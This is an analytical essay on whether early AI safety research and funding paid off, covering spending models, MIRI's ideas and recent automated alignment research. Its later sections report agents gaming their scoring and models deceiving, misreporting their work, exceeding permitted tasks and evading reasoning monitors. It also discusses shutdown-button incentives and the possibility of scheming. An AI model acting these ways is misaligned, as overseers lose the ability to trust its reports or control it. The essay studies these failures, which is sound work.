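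His second model assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work. If the field grows exponentially, someone who increases its total by 1% today leaves it 1% larger from then on. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% is equally useful whenever AI arrives, so the early case loses its special advantage. The comparison now depends on how much work it takes to add 1%, which grows with the amount people have already done. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

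Cotton-Barratt thought the right answer was somewhere between the two, and took the models as only weak support for doing more work on an early arrival. People with different estimates could easily reach opposite conclusions. Multiplying the lowest figures in the first three rows makes work on the later case about eight times as valuable, while multiplying the highest makes work on the early case about 150 times as valuable. The assumption of logarithmic returns matters just as much. If returns did not diminish at all, the first model would lose its factor of ten, and work on the later case would be three times as valuable.

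The report compares two aims for work done in 2015, so it does not directly address whether anyone should have started in 2005. But its reasoning suggests that a researcher-year was worth more in 2005, when the total was so small, at least if AI had come early.

Cotton-Barratt also explained why such work would tend to look foolish afterwards. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people looking back with a better understanding will think the chance was effectively zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. The same hindsight could mislead anyone who judges the work of 2005 by the fact that human-level AI did not arrive in the following ten or fifteen years.

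### How fast a funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly a funder should spend its money. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, which they estimated at about $4 billion. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save the money and earn a return.

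Spending on research or influence has diminishing returns. Their best guess is that doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the budget for influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Old research gradually loses relevance, and influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

In the model, research and influence together make up the world's "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each possible arrival year, the model multiplies the probability of AGI arriving then by the chance that it goes well, and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest total. The next table shows what share of its money the funder should spend per year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

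| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The figures are approximate, and the article gives slightly different ones in places for the hard cases. Cook and Corlouer thought AI safety funders were spending at most 3%. All the figures are higher, so the funder should spend faster even with a median of 2050.

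If the problem is hard, when the funder should spend depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is near, the funder has no time to save, so it spends fast. If AGI is distant, early spending achieves little because preparedness is still on the flat beginning of the curve, so the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

A poorer funder should save more for the same reason, which seems to count against spending in 2005, when SIAI and its donors had very little. But in the model, small budgets also achieve more per dollar over the whole period. When the funder's starting money rises from $4 million to $40 million, its score (the chance of success, with later successes counting for less) rises from 3.1% to 4.4%, or about 0.36 percentage points per $10 million. An increase from $4 billion to $4.4 billion adds only about 0.04 points per $10 million. So the first few million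 dollars can be the most valuable even if the best plan is to save some of them for a while.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness, particularly for people who expect AGI to be far off, was that it doesn't properly account for research that academics or companies would do anyway. If they do enough of it, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The inputs are also very rough. Users can set about forty, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his guesses, "sometimes no more". A reader who had studied similar questions thought this general kind of model was on the right track if one funder controlled all the money, but that this one had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

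Saved money can also disappear. More than half of the wealth Cook used to derive the $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after the article appeared.

### How much a country should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in March 2025 how much of a country's income should go towards reducing the risk from AI. The question was inspired by Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. His main calculation counts only people already alive.

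Jones multiplies three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The result is safety spending as a fraction of what is left for consumption. With deliberately low values, he gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, or a little under 2% of GDP.

In the full model, each further dollar removes less of the risk. The baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the danger is twenty years away, it is still 10.2%.

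Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The baseline result also falls to zero if the risk is assumed to be 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective.

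The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's inputs. Ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000, and would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the remaining life of a typical American ten years from now at $7.5 million, so this reduction is worth about $25,000 per person. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. With the full cost included, even the first dollar would cost more than it returned in the baseline case. The first dollar would be worth spending if the risk were 5%, a median answer in a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

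His assumptions also let us test the $10 million in the break-even example, which is about 0.4 millionths of a year's American GDP. If spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and half of the total risk is removable, $10 million removes a little over 1 part in 10 million of the total. The example required about 7 parts in 10 million. Although that threshold looks small, $10 million falls short of it if early money works no better than the average dollar of a huge national programme.

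Logarithmic returns lead to a very different answer. If every doubling of total spending removed 1% of the risk, raising the total from $10 million to $20 million would do as much good as raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion, and the smaller increase would exceed the break-even threshold about 15,000 times over.

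## What did the early work achieve, and would more have helped?

The early work produced a handful of ideas about how a powerful machine could go wrong, several of which AI researchers and companies still use, but almost nothing that an engineer could build into an AI system. More money for the same research in 2005 would probably not have changed that, because nobody knew what kind of system to study. More money for training people might have helped. But the circle around SIAI also helped start two of the companies that now build the most powerful AI, and that may have done more harm than its research did good.

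### The ideas of 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) came closest to a blueprint. The machine's main goal would be to become friendlier. Burden explains that it would use probability theory to revise its notion of friendliness as it gained experience. It would treat what the programmers told it as evidence about friendliness, not as the final definition, so their mistakes need not be permanent.

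Three years later Yudkowsky turned to what such a machine should ultimately aim for. His answer, "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), was that it should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where those improved wishes broadly agreed. For example, it would look for a cure for cancer if nearly everyone would still want one after learning all the facts, but it would not settle a religious dispute that still divided well-informed people. Burden describes CEV as a design philosophy, not something a programmer could implement, and notes that it left open how much agreement was enough.

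Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) predicted that goal-seeking systems, whatever their goals, would develop tendencies to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves, behave rationally and resist changes to their goals. Omohundro reasoned that a machine can't achieve its goal once someone has destroyed it, and that it will usually achieve more with more resources.

Bostrom later developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". He paired it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If both are right, greater intelligence won't make a machine good, contrary to what SIAI's founders first believed, and an intelligent machine with a trivial goal will still have reason to keep control.

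Around 2014, MIRI's researchers asked whether a machine could have a shutdown button that it had no reason to interfere with. They found such a button surprisingly hard to design. Suppose the machine gets 100 points for finishing its job. If it gets 0 for being shut down, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If it gets 150 for being shut down, it has a reason to provoke its owners into pressing the button.

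Even setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 can lead the machine to choose a reckless plan. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of 200 points and a 90% chance of none. On its own, it is worth 20 points on average, so the machine would reject it. With the button, the machine can get itself shut down whenever the plan fails and collect 100 points. The plan is then worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 points on average, which is more than the machine would get for doing the job properly.

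### Which ideas people still use

Researchers now measure the power-seeking behavior that people worried about in machines. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten common failures of language models, including power seeking and reward hacking. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants, is a small-scale version of the paperclip story.

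These tests don't confirm Omohundro's theory, though. He expected power seeking to emerge in advanced systems as a means to their ends. Chen and colleagues tested for it in Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model by the standards of 2026, and penalised it for grabbing advantages its task didn't require. A model of that size may simply be imitating people in the text it learned from.

The early ideas have also reached company policy. Silva (2026) observes in *Whose Safety?* that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In 2009, the AAAI panel had thought loss of control unlikely. OpenAI also has a threshold for AI that can help to improve AI, which was the first step in I. J. Good's 1965 argument. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is the company's first released model to meet the "High" level of that threshold,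 according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

CEV has had much less visible influence on later research. None of the ten failures Chen and colleagues discuss concerns what a superintelligence should ultimately aim for. The nearest heading in Silva's classification of safety research is "scalable oversight and value learning", but 113 of the 132 papers under it are about oversight, meaning how people can supervise systems whose work is hard to check.

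Agent foundations, MIRI's main line of research for several years from 2013, is the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal goal-directed agent should reason. The shutdown problem is a typical problem in the field. This research seems at first to have almost vanished. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts, and found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

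It didn't shrink in absolute terms. Silva counted only 34 safety papers in 2020, so 17.6% is about six papers, and 0.6% of the 1,282 papers in 2025 is about eight. Silva marks the 2020 shares as unstable because there were so few papers. The count also leaves out workshops, journals and unreviewed online papers, where much work of this kind appears.

The field published 1,248 more papers in 2025 than in 2020, and only about two of those were on agent foundations. Over the whole period, 72% of safety papers were about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Most newcomers evidently found these subjects more useful, or at least easier to publish on, since 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and a theorem about ideal agents gives researchers nothing to measure.

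A small share of papers is poor evidence that a subject doesn't matter. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about scheming, controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk, even though companies treat several of these dangers as grounds for holding a model back.

### What the early researchers missed

Researchers in the 2000s mostly pictured a machine that worked out the best way to achieve a goal its programmers had written. The systems that came closest to general intelligence turned out to be neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. Programmers don't write goals into these networks. Training shapes their behaviour, and nobody can reliably tell what the networks have learned to pursue.

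This made the architecture in *Creating Friendly AI* useless as a guide to building anything, and Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. It also changed the problem. In 2004 the only practical way to tell a machine what people care about was to spell it out, whereas a modern language model learns much of this from ordinary writing. But a system that can describe human values won't necessarily act on them, and its makers can't inspect its internals to check whether it will.

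Hibbard came closer to current practice in 2005, when he argued for putting ethics into a learning machine's rewards. Companies now use various kinds of rewards to train language models, and reward hacking is one of the problems they run into.

MIRI was still underestimating language models much later. In its January 2024 strategy update, it admitted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, "were more impressive than some of us expected" (MIRI, 2024).

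The general arguments held up better than the designs after the change because they require only that a machine pursue goals. Early language models hardly did so, but companies have since trained newer ones to carry out long tasks on their own. Burden still doubts that every advanced system will behave like the theory's ideal goal-pursuer, since people have general intelligence and often act out of anger or sadness.

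### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In the January update, MIRI said that alignment research, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what the problem required, and that most of the wider field was working on irrelevant questions. MIRI had switched to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this had "largely failed". MIRI therefore prioritised policy and public communication, and set out to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

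It repeated the verdict at the end of the year. MIRI (2024) said that research there and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It also gave its spending for 2019 to 2023, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year. That is roughly seven times what it had spent each year between 2010 and 2013. (Since 2018 MIRI had kept most new results private by default, so outsiders can't easily judge what the money bought.)

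This is the best available evidence that more money for the same kind of research would not have solved the problem. MIRI had committed staff and several years of secure funding but was still disappointed. An extra million dollars in 2005 would have gone to a smaller and less experienced organisation.

Yet the judgement that the research progressed "too slowly" depends partly on when AGI is expected. In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers gave their forecasts for AGI, and the median was nine years. Someone who expected it in 2080 could consider the same results a respectable start. If progress was too slow for the time available, starting earlier was one of the few things that could have helped, provided the research was leading toward a solution.

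Some people doubt that anyone had given the problem a fair try. A commenter on MIRI's update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed their own approach to it, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that light supposedly travelled through. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped the assumption that the ether existed. On this view, the field needed more people who thought differently from one another, and it could still solve the technical problem within ten years.

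Yudkowsky and Soares take almost the opposite view. They think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all, and should first find ways to make people smarter. If they are right, hiring another hundred researchers in 2005 would have achieved very little.

The failure of ten or twenty people with similar ideas to solve alignment is weak evidence about what two hundred people with different ideas would have found. If thousands had really tried and failed over twenty years, that would be good evidence that the problem is beyond us for now.

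### Recruits, donors and AI companies

MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012 its main aim was to build communities concerned with threats to human survival and with clear thinking, so it is fair to judge those years by the people and money they attracted. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the ideas of the previous decade and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden thinks the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in 2015 was more than SIAI had spent in total up to 2013, and it paid for research by teams with no previous connection to SIAI.

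Musk might have become worried without the book, and the book might have existed without SIAI, so nobody can credit the whole gift to the early work. But if that work raised the chance of the gift by 20 percentage points, it added an expected $2 million from one donor. MIRI later helped set up shared offices for other groups, including Redwood Research, which now receives far larger grants than SIAI ever did.

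Silva thinks the early vocabulary had a downside, because defining safety by catastrophe has obscured racism and other existing harms. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers, and none of the safety papers names Black communities. Part of the gap exists because Silva classed most research on social bias as ethics. But safety research has grown much faster than ethics research since 2020, and what counts as safety affects which tests companies build.

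A more damaging charge is that people around SIAI helped bring advanced AI closer. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they started the company. Peter Thiel, SIAI's most important donor, met them through the Summit and became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn invested as well. Musk and Sam Altman had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* before they co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Thiel was among those who pledged money to it.

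Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a well-known critic, but he was in a position to know.

One reply is that the acceleration was small. Legg was already working on general AI when he met Thiel. The 2012 breakthrough in neural networks came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, which had no connection with SIAI. By 2015 Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing heavily, so someone would have built large language models before long anyway.

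Another reply is that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it was better for them to have heard the warnings. Several researchers from MIRI and FHI later joined DeepMind and OpenAI to work on safety, and a company whose founders had never thought about the danger might not have hired them.

Competition has weakened that advantage. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety, and the field gained another leading company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing intensely to build more advanced models, although both have said that it would make sense to pace development.

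Even a small acceleration of AI development could have cancelled the benefits of more early work. Farquhar estimates that spending on AI safety roughly doubled each year from 2014 to 2016. If the field had started 2014 at twice its actual size and grown at the same rate, it would have reached each later size one year sooner, at an initial cost of $1.75 million. Bringing advanced AI forward by one year would cancel that gain.

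This comparison probably overstates the value of the head start, since much of the later growth depended on donors who had not yet made their money and who might have given the same amounts regardless. It also assumes every year is equally valuable, but a year just before powerful AI arrives is worth more to safety researchers than a year in 2014, because the field will have more people, better tools and the actual systems to study.

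### AI systems that do alignment research

Recent progress in automating alignment research supports the view that this research could wait. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five AI agents, which they called "automated alignment researchers". Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

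The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model was honest in 60% of test cases and training raised that to 90%, the method had gained 30 of the 40 possible points, for a score of 75%. The program combined several tests so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on any one of them, and it rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

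For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also beat people, under rules that favoured the agents. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their proposals covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the human proposals on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents made about 150 attempts at each failure. Picking the best of that many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than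 it is.

The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computer that trained the small model. At the agent's rate, the $645,000 that SIAI spent in 2010 would run one agent nonstop for eighteen years. A donor who had saved the money until 2026 could have bought far more of this kind of research than existed in the 2000s.

However, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that researchers can already measure, and they warn that automation is more dangerous where people can't tell good work from bad. People would have that difficulty with some of the work on the central worry of the 2000s, which was how to stay in control of a machine much more capable than its supervisors. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this difficulty and a worse one, that the agents may be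 scheming. The essay still predicts that automated researchers will be extremely helpful in testing ways to evaluate AI systems.

A monitoring program has already found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues examined. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the current model's written reasoning tends to reveal it, but warns that future models' reasoning may not.

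An earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, came closer to the problem of supervising a more capable machine. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers. Anthropic has also let Claude Sonnet 5 design alignment training for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training, and the scores covered only the ten failures.

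The agents also depend on earlier human work. People chose or built the tests, and improvements from optimising for just one test did not carry over to others. On sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the agents' proposals were versions of a single published technique. Most of this groundwork dates from the 2020s, so it is better evidence for starting before the crisis than for starting in 2005. Wen and colleagues add that promising directions far outnumber the people to pursue them. Training people earlier could have eased that shortage.

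### GPT-6.1 Astra

Advanced AI has arrived before anyone can reliably align it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle more complex work with less human help and had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In this case a more advanced model did not behave better, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

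OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. Someone who favours late work could see this as a success, because the company tested a real system, found a fault and quickly released an improved version, none of which would have been possible in 2005.

The successor was not clearly safer than the model customers already had. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. In some tests it was better at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust because a model may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

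OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that it resumed after cutting off their internet access. Removing access limits the damage a model can do but doesn't make it better aligned.

A technical paper from 2005 probably wouldn't have prevented these faults, because they arise from ways of training large neural networks that nobody was using then. Earlier work might have produced more people able to study such faults, and agreement on who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself.

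### Work that depended least on the design

The record since 2001 suggests that early work lasted longer the less it assumed about the machine.

| Kind of work | What people had to know about the design | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and recruiting people | Very little | Several recruits later worked on safety at AI companies |
| Building institutions | Very little | FHI closed in 2024, and MIRI turned to policy |
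| General arguments, such as instrumental convergence | That the machine would pursue goals | Researchers and companies still use them |
| Choosing the machine's ultimate aim, as in CEV | How a goal gets into a machine | Few researchers pursue it |
| Designing a safe architecture | Almost everything | Obsolete within a few years |
| Tests and training methods for real systems | Almost everything | Hardly possible until the 2010s |

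General arguments took few resources to produce and stayed relevant, but a field needs only a limited number of them. By 2014, a single book contained the main ones. Ten times as many philosophers might have found the remaining gaps sooner, or noticed earlier that a learned system would have no written goal, but they would soon have been held back by having nothing to test.

Institutions could have prepared for several kinds of AI at once, because working out who should inspect a company's tests, or who could stop a release, doesn't require knowing whether the system will be a neural network. But a body set up for this in 2005 would have had nothing to inspect, and it might have lost its funding or purpose while it waited. FHI closed after nineteen years, just as the subject became urgent.

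Training people looks like the best use of a small sum. If a doctoral student in machine learning cost $50,000 a year in 2005 (an illustrative figure), $1 million would have paid for four five-year doctorates. Probably between five and ten researchers worldwide were working on the problem full-time in early 2011, so four more would have been a large addition. The graduates would also have known the methods of mainstream AI, which SIAI's staff mostly did not, and could have moved into neural networks when the rest of the field did.

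The risk was that they would use the training to build more powerful AI, as Legg did two years after his exchange with Yudkowsky about Friendliness.
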